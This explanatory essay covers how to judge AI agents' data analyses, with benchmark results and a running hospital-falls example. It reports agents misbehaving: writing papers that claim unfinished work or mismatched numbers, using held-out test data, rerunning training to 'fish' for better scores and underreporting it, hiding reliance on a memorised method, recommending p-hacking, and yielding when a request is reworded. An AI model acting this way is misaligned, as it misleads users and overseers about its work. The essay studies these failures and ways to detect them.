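Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 99 questions about real biological datasets. For example, a question may ask which gene researchers switched off in a set of samples, or which virus infected a patient. The answers come from facts about how the data was produced or from a separate laboratory test, so they do not depend on anyone's interpretation of the data. Each question's author had to submit a worked analysis showing that the signal is in the data. Up to five human experts attempted each question. Anthropic calls the 76 questions that at least one expert solved "human-solvable" and the 23 that none solved "human-difficult".

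Each model tried every question five times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4 per cent on the human-solvable questions and 23.5 per cent on the difficult ones. Its successes were also less consistent on the difficult questions. Of the human-solvable questions it solved at least once, it solved 86 per cent at least four times out of five. Of the difficult questions it solved at least once, it solved only 44 per cent that often, and another 44 per cent just once or twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share solved at least four times fell further, from 75 per cent on the human-solvable questions to 22 per cent on the difficult ones.

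These percentages for the difficult set are rough. Together with the average score, they imply that Opus 4.6 solved only nine of the 23 questions at least once, four of them reliably and four once or twice. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, did the consistency analysis, and Anthropic's researchers judged it sound.

Later models score higher on a shortened version of the benchmark. In July 2026 Anthropic withdrew three of the human-solvable questions and six of the difficult ones after outside feedback. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 91.4 per cent on the remaining human-solvable questions and 51.8 per cent on the remaining difficult ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3 and 44.1 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.1 and 28.8 per cent. Part of the improvement on the difficult set may come from the withdrawals. If those six questions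 were unanswerable, Opus 4.6's 23.5 per cent on 23 questions would become about 32 per cent on the remaining 17.

Anthropic published only average scores for these later models. A model that averages about 50 per cent might solve half of the questions every time and never solve the other half, or it might solve every question in about half of its attempts. More runs would help only in the second case.

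An attempt can also fail because it runs out of time or tokens. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) gave 60 of the BioMysteryBench questions to Gemini 3.8 Flash and ended each attempt after 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens. With minimal instructions, the model solved 56.7 per cent, but 61 of its 180 attempts reached a limit before it gave an answer. In the first of three rounds, 87.8 per cent of the attempts that finished were right. With a long guide to a bioinformatician's working methods added, the model solved only 46.7 per cent. The software sent the guide again at every step, and 88 attempts reached a limit. Kassis could count these failures because an attempt that reached a limit produced no answer. If the hospital's agent used up its budget on half of the wards and then wrote a fluent summary, the reader would have no such sign that the other wards were missing.

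Each BioMysteryBench question specifies what kind of thing to look for, unlike the hospital's request. When a model fails on the benchmark, it usually gives an answer that is marked wrong. In an open-ended search, the same failure may leave the pattern out of the report. Sensitivity is therefore probably lower when the request is to "find anything interesting".

### How many runs it takes to find a pattern

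Let p be the probability that a single run reports a certain pattern. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs reports it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each run misses the pattern with probability 1 − p, so all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, the probability that at least one run finds the pattern is 94.5 per cent for 13 runs and 95.6 per cent for 14. The table gives the number of runs needed to reach 95 per cent.

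| Probability of finding the pattern in one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

If Opus 4.6 solves a question in one attempt out of five, a researcher who asks it once will probably miss the answer. Asking 14 times will probably produce the right answer at least once, but it will also produce several others, and the researcher will need some way to tell which is right.

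The formula applies to one pattern at a time, and its results are too optimistic when researchers apply it to an average. Suppose that half of the patterns in a dataset are invisible to the model, perhaps because they depend on a field it never opens, and that it finds each of the others with probability 0.4 in each run. The average over all patterns is 0.2, for which the table gives 14 runs. After 14 runs the model will have found about 50 per cent of the patterns, which is almost all of the visible half and none of the rest, and more runs would not find the rest.

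Published results show the same effect. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office, shopping and data-analysis tasks, with three attempts at each. A single attempt succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Opus 5 would have solved 99.3 per cent of the tasks at least once. It actually solved 87.0 per cent at least once and 73.1 per cent all three times. It failed about 14 of the 108 tasks in every attempt. Similarly, with a 23.5 per cent chance on each of the 23 difficult BioMysteryBench questions, Opus 4.6 would have solved about 17 of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved nine.

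A model can fail a question five times and still be able to solve it. If it has a 20% chance of solving the question on each attempt, it will fail all five about a third of the time. With more attempts, Opus 4.6 might therefore solve some of the 14 questions it never solved. The data can't be used to tell which ones, because it failed each of the 14 five times.

Finding every pattern is harder still. If a report includes each of ten patterns with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it includes all ten only 35 per cent of the time. In Anthropic's results on 1,235 legal tasks, each with a checklist of typically 56 criteria, Claude Opus 5 met 93.7 per cent of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 23.6 per cent of the tasks. Not every unmet criterion is an omission, but the second figure is more relevant to a reader who needs a complete answer.

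### Estimating how much two searches both missed

The overlap between two searches can indicate how much both of them missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one search of the hospital's data reports 40 patterns and a second reports 30, and that 20 patterns appear in both lists. The first search found 20 of the second search's 30 patterns, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the patterns in the data, its 40 findings imply a total of 60. In general,

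estimated total = (findings in the first search × findings in the second) / findings in both

which here gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different patterns, so about 10 remain unseen. With numbers this small, the estimated total has a standard error of about five, and the number unseen could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 20.

The method assumes that the second search is no more likely to find a pattern the first one found than any other pattern. Two runs of the same model rarely meet this condition, because both tend to find the obvious patterns and overlook the same obscure ones. Suppose the data contains 100 patterns, 40 obvious and 60 obscure, and each run finds each obvious pattern with probability 0.9 and each obscure one with probability 0.1. On average, a run reports 42 patterns, and the two lists share 33. The formula then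 gives a total of 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53. Together the runs have found 51 different patterns, so the hospital would conclude that two or three are missing when 49 are.

Patterns that neither run can find don't affect the calculation. In the first example, the estimate would still be 60 if the data contained another 40 patterns of a kind the model never looks for. The estimate is therefore best read as a rough minimum. If the second search is of a different kind, such as one by an experienced nurse or a program that tests every pair of fields, the two searches are less likely to miss the same patterns, though they may still both miss some.

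False findings, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each list contains five spurious patterns that the other lacks, removing them leaves 35 and 25 findings, with 20 shared, and the estimate falls from 60 to about 44. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded findings are the same, and missed matches shrink the overlap and raise the estimate. The hospital should therefore check the findings and match them before it calculates the estimate.

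### Measuring sensitivity with planted signals

A planted signal is a known pattern that researchers insert into the data to measure how often a search finds it. In a copy of its records, the hospital could change the dates of some falls on one ward so that more of them occur on Thursdays. It would then give the agent the usual request, without mentioning the change, and check whether the report includes the pattern. After many trials with different patterns, the share that the agent reports is an estimate of its sensitivity.

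Suppose the hospital plants 40 patterns, one at a time, and the agent reports 24. The estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.74. This average may combine very different sensitivities to large and small effects. If 20 of the patterns doubled the rate of falls and 20 raised it by a quarter, the agent might have found 18 of the first group and 6 of the second, giving a sensitivity of about 0.9 for large effects and 0.3 for small ones.

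The hospital has to plant the patterns early enough to test the whole process. If it changes a finished table of labels, it learns nothing about losses during retrieval or labelling. To test retrieval, it could add invented reports that describe a fall as "found on floor" and never use the word "fall". Careless planting can make the test too easy. If every altered report has a time ending in :00, the agent may detect the alteration rather than the pattern.

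The most serious limitation is that people can plant only the kinds of pattern they have thought of. An agent with a high score can find patterns like those but may still miss others. Existing benchmarks have the same limitation. BioMysteryBench resembles a test with planted signals because its creators knew the answers and showed that the signals were there. CompBioBench, by Genentech and Roche, is even closer to such a test because its 100 tasks use artificial or deliberately altered data. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81 per cent of these tasks and 69 per cent of the hardest ones. A hospital could not use either figure as the sensitivity of its own search, because its data are different and its question is much vaguer.

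### How much weight a null result can bear

When a search reports no pattern, the strength of that null result as evidence depends on the search's sensitivity, through the formula given earlier for completeness claims. Suppose the hospital initially thinks it equally likely that falls do or do not depend on the weekday, and the search has a sensitivity of 0.6 for such patterns. Of 100 hospitals like this one, 50 would have the pattern, and the search would find it in 30 and miss it in 20. It would also report nothing in the 50 hospitals without the pattern. So 20 of the 70 null results, or 29 per cent, would come from hospitals that have the pattern. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a weekday pattern from 50 to 29 per cent, which is not enough to rule it out.

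The table gives the probability that a pattern exists after a search has failed to report it.

| Probability before the search | Sensitivity 0.3 | Sensitivity 0.6 | Sensitivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

If the hospital had good reason to expect the pattern, it remains about as likely as not even after a sensitive search finds nothing. The result also depends on the search's sensitivity, which is uncertain. Over the interval from 0.45 to 0.74, a starting probability of one half falls to between about 35 and 21 per cent.

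False findings weaken a null result further. If the search would falsely report a dependence on the weekday in 20 per cent of the 50 hospitals without one, only 40 of them would produce a null result. The probability that a hospital with a null result has the dependence would then be 20 in 60, or 33 per cent.

A second null result may add a lot of evidence or none. If each run has an independent 0.6 chance of finding any given pattern, two null results reduce the probability that a pattern exists from one half to 14 per cent. But the sensitivity could also be 0.6 because the agent always finds 60 per cent of patterns and never finds the rest. In that case, the first null result reduces the probability to 29 per cent, and repeating the search does not reduce it further. The hospital can test which case is closer to the truth by running the agent several times on each planted pattern and checking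 whether it misses the same ones each time.

A hospital that has done this can be more precise than "we found no other patterns." It could write that the search found no effect of the weekday on falls, and that in tests it detected 18 of 20 planted patterns that doubled the rate but only 6 of 20 that raised it by a quarter. Readers would then know that a large effect is unlikely and that the search could easily have missed a small one.

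## Patterns that are not in the data

A search can also report a pattern that does not exist. This is called an artefact, and it comes from the procedure rather than the thing studied. An agent can create one by making a mistake in its code, copying a number from the wrong line of a log, repeating something the model learned in training, or making so many comparisons that some look striking by chance. Recounting the hospital's records will expose some of these artefacts, but it will confirm a pattern that arose by chance.

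### Code that runs but computes the wrong thing

When code crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but it gets no warning if the code runs to the end and calculates the wrong thing.

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The hospital's agent could make a similar mistake if it read only the first 500 characters of each report. It might conclude that night staff rarely give the cause of a fall, when they give it at the end.

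In a later round with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the models relied on first attempts in research tasks and struggled to identify the key findings. Both weaknesses make artefacts more likely to reach the reader, because an agent that keeps its first attempt doesn't go back to a faulty setting, and may put the resulting artefact at the top of its report if it can't tell which results matter.

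Sometimes the code is correct but the statistical method is wrong for the data. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 detected outliers in a dataset, fitted a linear regression anyway, and reported a false discovery. Suppose that 19 of the hospital's wards show no relation between overtime and falls, while one very large ward has far more of both. A straight line fitted to all 20 wards slopes upward because of that one ward. *Fisher-R1* introduces P-Bench to measure how often agents make such mistakes. It contains 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data, and experts have checked the correct p-value and conclusion for each.

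Another common fault is data leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the data a model uses to predict it. If the hospital predicts falls from a form that nurses fill in only after a fall, the predictions will look excellent but be useless. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examines 96 collections of code and results by research agents and finds at least one inconsistency between claims and code in 28 of them. The most common problems were substantial differences between the described method and the code (10 cases) and leakage (7 cases). Rerunning the saved code is a poor test for this kind of error, because in eight of the collections it reproduced the reported numbers even though the code did not support the claims. An automated check that read the code without running it caught seven of these eight.

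### Reports that do not match the work

An agent can also report a different analysis from the one it ran. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, most by researchers at US national laboratories. An original author of each paper proposed the direction and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers by comparing each with the agent's code and logs. It found that 114 failed an integrity check, often for several reasons.

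| Problem | Papers affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results of the method used for comparison are wrong | 15 |
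| Values typed into the code appear as computed results | 2 |

A paper fails the strict check if it violates any one of about 18 criteria. On average, the agents met about 72 per cent of the criteria, and six of the nine agents produced no paper that met at least 90 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of 15 papers passing the strict check, but it was also the judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed 6. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the most honest, so Astra's higher ratings for them may be justified, but the share of papers that pass depends on the judge.

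One of the false claims of completed work came from a faulty check. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite contrary evidence. Similarly, an agent that loads 11 of the hospital's 12 wards and then checks only those 11 will not detect that a ward is missing.

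Agents seem to invent numbers less often than they mix up real ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 reported results that the agent's files did not support. Of these, 47 did occur in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for the agent's new method, but that score belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. Another reported that a quantum circuit had grown by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step had taken. Nothing in the files supported the other six numbers. The agents may have invented them, copied them from earlier papers, or calculated them without saving the result.

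Finding a number in the data doesn't show that a report uses it correctly. Suppose the hospital's report gives ward C a rate of 4.2 falls per 1,000 patient days, but the figure belongs to ward B. A reader who searches the log for "4.2" will find it and may conclude that the report is right. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this kind of search, it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. They then wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The program certified 85 numbers, about a quarter of the total. Of these, 78 were correct, but so were most of the numbers it left uncertified. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised nearly all the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

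Building checks into the process can help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 experiment called EviBound in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none. The agent's claims matched its results only after the software required verification. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which a lead agent delegated work to other agents and had instructions to double-check it. The other agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The lead agent found the problem each time, so none of these errors reached the final papers. Two case studies are too few to show how often such checking works.

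### Answers recalled from training

A model may repeat from memory what researchers have found in a famous dataset instead of doing the analysis, as some agents did with the football data in the pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues. The answer may be correct, but a reader will mistake it for new evidence.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a way of training AI models that works as well as SDPO, a recent human invention. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score. It derived its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO but didn't mention this in its write-up. Owen and Bye could tell from the log, which shows that Astra searched the starting code for the word "SDPO". They attribute most of the score to memorisation. Unlike looking up an answer online, remembering one usually leaves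 no command in the log.

Recent work on proteins shows how to detect recall. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, each standing for one of 20 common amino acids. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins, asked which amino acid came next, and repeated the test on copies with their letters shuffled. A model that knows only which letters are common should do equally well on both. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54 per cent of the time on real proteins and 9 per cent on shuffled ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 and 7.5 per cent. For models from other companies, the difference was at most 3 percentage points. All the models were given the same sequences, so the latest Claude models must have learned something about protein sequences in training. They also did better on proteins from larger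 families, which would have supplied more training examples.

This leaves open whether the models had memorised these 668 proteins or learned rules that apply to others. Tu and a colleague repeated the test on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each shared less than half of its sequence with any previously known protein. The latest Claude models could still predict these proteins, so they had not simply memorised the sequences.

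In Tu's test, the answer was not in the prompt, so success on real proteins revealed knowledge from training. In a data analysis, the answer should be in the data, so a user can check whether an agent analysed the data by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose the agent reports that most falls in a hospital happen at night, which it might have read in many published studies. The hospital can give it a copy of the records in which every time is 12 hours later. If the agent still says that most falls happen at night, it did not get the answer from the records.

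The hospital's records are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised them. Its training data can still include findings from other hospitals, and it can predict the same findings here, just as Claude could predict proteins it had never seen. Using unpublished data therefore rules out recall of a particular result, but testing whether the agent relied on general knowledge requires altered data.

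Researchers disagree about how much of the models' skill with proteins is recall. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's three-dimensional shape as a human expert would, monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation, and concluded that frontier models rely on recall. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predicted shapes reasonably well with access to databases of known proteins, and much less well without it. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes proteins that GPT-6 models designed using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five different targets. The dispute matters less for those proteins, because a laboratory can test whether a protein binds without knowing how the model designed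 it.

### False findings from many comparisons

Even an agent that makes no mistakes and recalls nothing will report false patterns if it tests enough hypotheses. At the conventional 5 per cent significance level, a test for a nonexistent effect comes out significant 5 per cent of the time. If the 40 yes-or-no facts in the earlier example were all unrelated, testing all 780 pairs would produce about 39 significant relationships.

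How many of the findings are false depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and that each test has 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect. The agent will make

50 × 0.80 = 40 true findings

950 × 0.05 = 47.5 false findings

More than half of its findings are false. If the hospital's nurses had instead proposed 100 hypotheses from experience and half of them were true, the same tests would give 40 true findings and only 2.5 false ones. A p-value of 0.04 looks the same in both cases, but it is much more likely to be a false alarm in the first.

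Human researchers have always faced this problem, but agents make it worse because each test takes so little effort. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. An employee disappointed with the result can request another measure, subgroup or time period and get the answer in seconds. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended p-hacking, for example by removing the readings from unfavourable days. The article also cites a study by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), as evidence that rewording a request can get past an agent's refusal. The user asks whether there is any valid reason to remove a bad day, instead of asking the agent to remove it.

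Agents do not always behave this way. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents started with more appealing claims but dropped them for negative results. Seven of 11 people had expected the agent to p-hack or pick out favourable results. The difference may be partly due to what the user wants, since the employee running an A/B test usually hopes for a positive answer and can keep asking.

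The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests a p-value has to be below 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 per cent. But if all 50 true effects are just large enough to be detected 80 per cent of the time at the ordinary threshold, only about five will pass the corrected one.

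The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less severe. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

0.05 × k / 1,000

It then accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its own limit. For independent tests, and for some kinds of related tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones at or below 5 per cent. In the example, it would accept about 14 true findings and one false one. That suits the hospital if staff plan to investigate each finding. If the hospital would reorganise the night shift based on a single finding, the stricter correction is safer.

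Both corrections require knowing the number of tests. If the agent made 200 comparisons and reported three, the hospital has to correct for all 200, which it can count only if it kept the log. The logged number may still be too low. An agent that plots falls by hour, sees a peak at 15:00 and tests only that hour has run one formal test but has in effect compared all 24 hours.

### Choosing the best of several runs

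Running the whole analysis several times and keeping the most interesting report has the same effect as making more comparisons. If an effect does not exist and each of ten independent runs tests it at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one run finds it significant is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

Ten runs on the same records are not independent. If they all performed exactly the same calculation, they would all give the same result, and the chance that at least one reports a false pattern would remain 5 per cent, the same as for a single run. In practice the runs make somewhat different choices, such as how long a shift change lasts, so the chance usually lies between 5 per cent and the 40 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

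A p-value of 0.03 from a single planned test means that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 3 per cent of the time. If 0.03 is the lowest p-value from ten independent runs, chance alone would produce a value that low about 26 per cent of the time. If the report leaves out the number of runs, readers cannot tell which case applies and so cannot interpret the p-value.

Owen and Bye found that agents select in this way too. Training an AI model involves some randomness, so two nearly identical training runs give slightly different scores. When Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made little progress at their task of inventing a better method, both repeated nearly identical runs until they got better scores by chance. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model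 in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Fable 5 claimed an improvement that its method had not produced.

Choosing between attempts is harmless when the choice does not favour a particular result, but the agent then needs another way to recognise the best one. In Zheng's test, agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts at a protein's structure. An agent that picks the "best" of ten analyses of falls may therefore be picking the one that looks most convincing.

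*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that rerunning the reported model with the reported settings may give similar output even if the researcher chose those settings because they gave the desired conclusion. The same applies when researchers choose between models to label their data, which Baumann and colleagues call LLM hacking. A matching rerun shows only that the chosen settings give that result, and readers still don't know which settings gave a different one.

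### Fixing the plan in advance

One defence is to decide on the analysis before seeing any results. Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister a study by publishing the hypothesis, the measures and the statistical test before they collect the data. The hospital's plan could state that it will compare the rate of falls in the 60 minutes after a shift change with the rate at other times, leave out reports without a time, and run one named test. Anything else the agent finds would count as exploratory, which means it suggests a hypothesis for later study. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes an audit that builds the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis into the software.

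Preregistration works because researchers can't analyse data that they have not collected. This protection disappears when the data are a language model's output. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* explains that anyone can run a released model immediately and as often as they like, so a researcher could try 20 prompts, find one that works and then "preregister" it. The paper's remedy is to commit to a plan for a model that does not exist yet. This should help, though if the new model makes the same systematic errors as the old one, a prompt chosen to exploit them may still give the desired result. For its main question, the hospital can do something simpler and write the plan now, then apply it to next year's falls.

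Someone also has to check that the agent followed the plan. In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined, the judge had found violations of 27 per cent of the criteria about keeping to a method stated in advance. Some differences were small, such as nine repetitions where the paper reported ten, or 320 rounds of training where it reported 400. A small difference can be harmless, but it can also make a result significant when it otherwise would not be.

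### Shuffled data as a control

Running the search on a shuffled copy of the data shows what it reports when there is nothing to find. To test whether the causes of falls depend on the weekday, the hospital can randomly reassign the weekdays among the 4,000 reports. Each report keeps its cause and the number of falls on each weekday stays the same, but any real connection between cause and weekday is gone. If the agent still reports that equipment failures are more common on Mondays, the pattern is an artefact. The complementary test is a planted signal, which measures how often the search finds a pattern that is there.

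With enough shuffled copies, the hospital can calculate a p-value for the entire search. It runs the agent on the real data and on n shuffled copies, each time with the same instructions, and records the strongest pattern in each report on a common scale. If k of the shuffled copies give a pattern at least as strong as the one in the real data, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 shuffled copies give a pattern as strong as the one in the real data, the p-value is 5 in 100, or 0.05, because the real data is counted too. There is no need to count the agent's comparisons, because the agent is just as free to make them on the shuffled copies. Gao and Xiao paid roughly $10 per agent to analyze trading data, and at that price 99 extra runs would cost about $1,000.

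What the hospital should shuffle depends on the pattern it is testing. Reassigning the weekdays among the falls leaves the total for each day unchanged, so it can't test whether falls are more common on Sundays. For that, the hospital would need to give each fall a random date. If wards differ in both their causes of falls and their busiest days, the hospital should shuffle only within each ward. Otherwise the shuffling also removes the differences between wards, and a pattern that comes from those differences will look like an effect of the weekday.

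Shuffling shows when a pattern comes from chance or a faulty search, but not when it comes from faulty records. If staff who forget to report a weekend fall enter it on Monday with the cause "unknown", that cause will be unusually common on Mondays. The pattern will disappear from every shuffled copy and so pass the test, even though late reporting produced it.

### Data that the agent has not seen

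The hospital can also withhold some of its records from the agent, let it explore the rest, and then test its findings on the withheld records. A pattern that arose by luck in the explored records has no more than the usual 5 per cent chance of being significant in the withheld ones.

Suppose the hospital splits its records into two equal halves and the agent tests the 1,000 hypotheses on the first. With less data, the power of each test falls from 80 to about 51 per cent, and the agent finds about 25 true and 47 false effects. When the hospital tests only these on the second half, about 13 true and 2 false effects remain. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did slightly better with the full data, but it required the total number of tests. With held-out data, the hospital needs to know only which findings it took to the final test, which is much easier to establish than the total when an agent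 has explored freely for hours.

The split must keep related records together. If the same patient's falls appear in both halves, a peculiarity of that patient can look like a confirmed pattern, so it is better to hold out whole patients, whole wards or the most recent months. The agent must also be unable to open the held-out records. In 23 of the 135 papers that Lee and colleagues tested, the judge found that the agent had used held-out data during development. Keeping the file on another computer is stronger protection than telling the agent not to open it.

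The agent should run the final test only once. If it sees that a finding has failed, adjusts its definition of a shift change and tries again, the held-out records have become part of the exploration and the hospital needs new ones. Records from the same hospital also reflect the same data entry practices. If 07:00 is only the form's default time, it will produce the same false peak in both halves of the data. A second hospital with a different form would give a better test.

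## What repeated runs can and cannot show

A hospital can rerun its agent on its own records the same afternoon, whereas getting records from a second hospital may take months. Ten runs on the same records add no new falls to the evidence. They show how much the answer depends on choices that the agent makes differently from run to run, but not how much it depends on choices that the agent makes the same way every time.

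### The error within a run and the spread between runs

An analysis normally comes with a standard error, which estimates how much the result would typically change if the hospital had recorded a different sample of falls and analysed it in the same way. Miao and colleagues call this sampling uncertainty. The spread between runs shows how much the result changes when the same falls are analysed differently, which they call analysis-space uncertainty.

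Suppose six runs estimate how much higher the rate of falls is in the hour after a shift change than in the rest of the day. The figures in the table are invented.

| Run | Entries at exactly 07:00 | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | +24% | 5 points |
| 2 | Left out | −1% | 5 points |
| 3 | Kept | +22% | 5 points |
| 4 | Left out | +1% | 5 points |
| 5 | Left out | 0% | 5 points |
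| 6 | Kept | +26% | 5 points |

Someone who saw only run 1 would put the difference between about 14 and 34 per cent, while run 5 alone would suggest between −10 and 10 per cent. Across all six runs, the mean estimate is 12 per cent and the standard deviation is 13 points, more than twice the standard error of any single run. The hospital should report that the estimates ranged from −1 to 26 per cent, that each had a standard error of about 5 points, and that nearly all of the spread comes from the 07:00 entries.

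Dividing the standard error by √6, which gives 2 points, is wrong because it treats the six runs as six separate samples of patients. Dividing the standard deviation by √6, which gives 5.4 points, is also misleading. It implies that more runs would settle the question, but sixty runs would still fall into the same two groups.

In real experiments, the spread between runs is often larger than the standard error. Gao and Xiao gave their agents six hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the range of the middle half of the estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the typical agent's standard error, and it was more than 3 times for four of the six. In the data on immigration and support for the welfare state that Miao and colleagues used, the estimates from the central 95 per cent of analyses spanned 2.8 times the width of the average confidence interval of one analysis. As with errors in labels, more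 data makes the spread larger relative to the standard error.

Repeated runs can also differ in whether they are right. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) graded agents that reused published neuroscience data. The grade changed between runs on over 20 per cent of subtasks, and on roughly 5 per cent it changed by three steps, from matching the correct result to being incorrect.

A handful of runs gives only a rough idea of the spread, because it can easily miss a choice that the agent makes rarely.

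### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Ten runs that agree look like ten witnesses, but they count as ten only if their errors are independent. Suppose that each of m runs has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent runs it would be σ² / m. The m correlated runs therefore carry as much information as

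m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten runs at ρ = 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred runs count as 1.98, and no number of runs can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 2.

The correlation describes errors over many questions, so researchers cannot estimate it from repeated answers to one. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined a small model's repeated answers to 500 mathematics problems. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.40, almost all of it because some problems were easier for the model than others. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. Repeated runs therefore resemble tosses of a biased coin whose bias depends on the question. More runs show which answer the model usually gives, but the researcher still does not know whether the question is one the model usually gets right.

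In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters judge ten times whether each of a set of answers agreed with a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Larger models may behave differently, but a hospital that labels each report ten times cannot assume that it has ten independent labels.

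In the extreme case, every run makes the same mistake. Suppose the hospital asks what share of its 4,000 falls led to a fracture. Its system marks each report as "open" or "closed", and in all ten runs the agent keeps only the closed ones because they look complete. Staff keep reports of serious falls open longer while they investigate. Of the 3,600 closed reports, 180 mention a fracture, and of the 400 open ones, 120 do. The true share is 300 out of 4,000, or 7.5 per cent, but every run gives 180 out of 3,600, or 5.0 per cent. The standard error is about 0.4 points and the spread between runs is zero, so the answer looks precise by both measures.

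The ten runs did not go wrong independently, because they all read the same column name and drew the same conclusion from it. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of going wrong, all ten would do so only about once in ten million attempts. But if the agent makes this kind of error in every run on one question in ten, and always answers the other nine correctly, its runs will agree on every question and one answer in ten will be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. It identifies them by drawing 15 more answers to a question the model got wrong and checking that they all mean the same as the original answer.

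### Whether a second provider's model makes different mistakes

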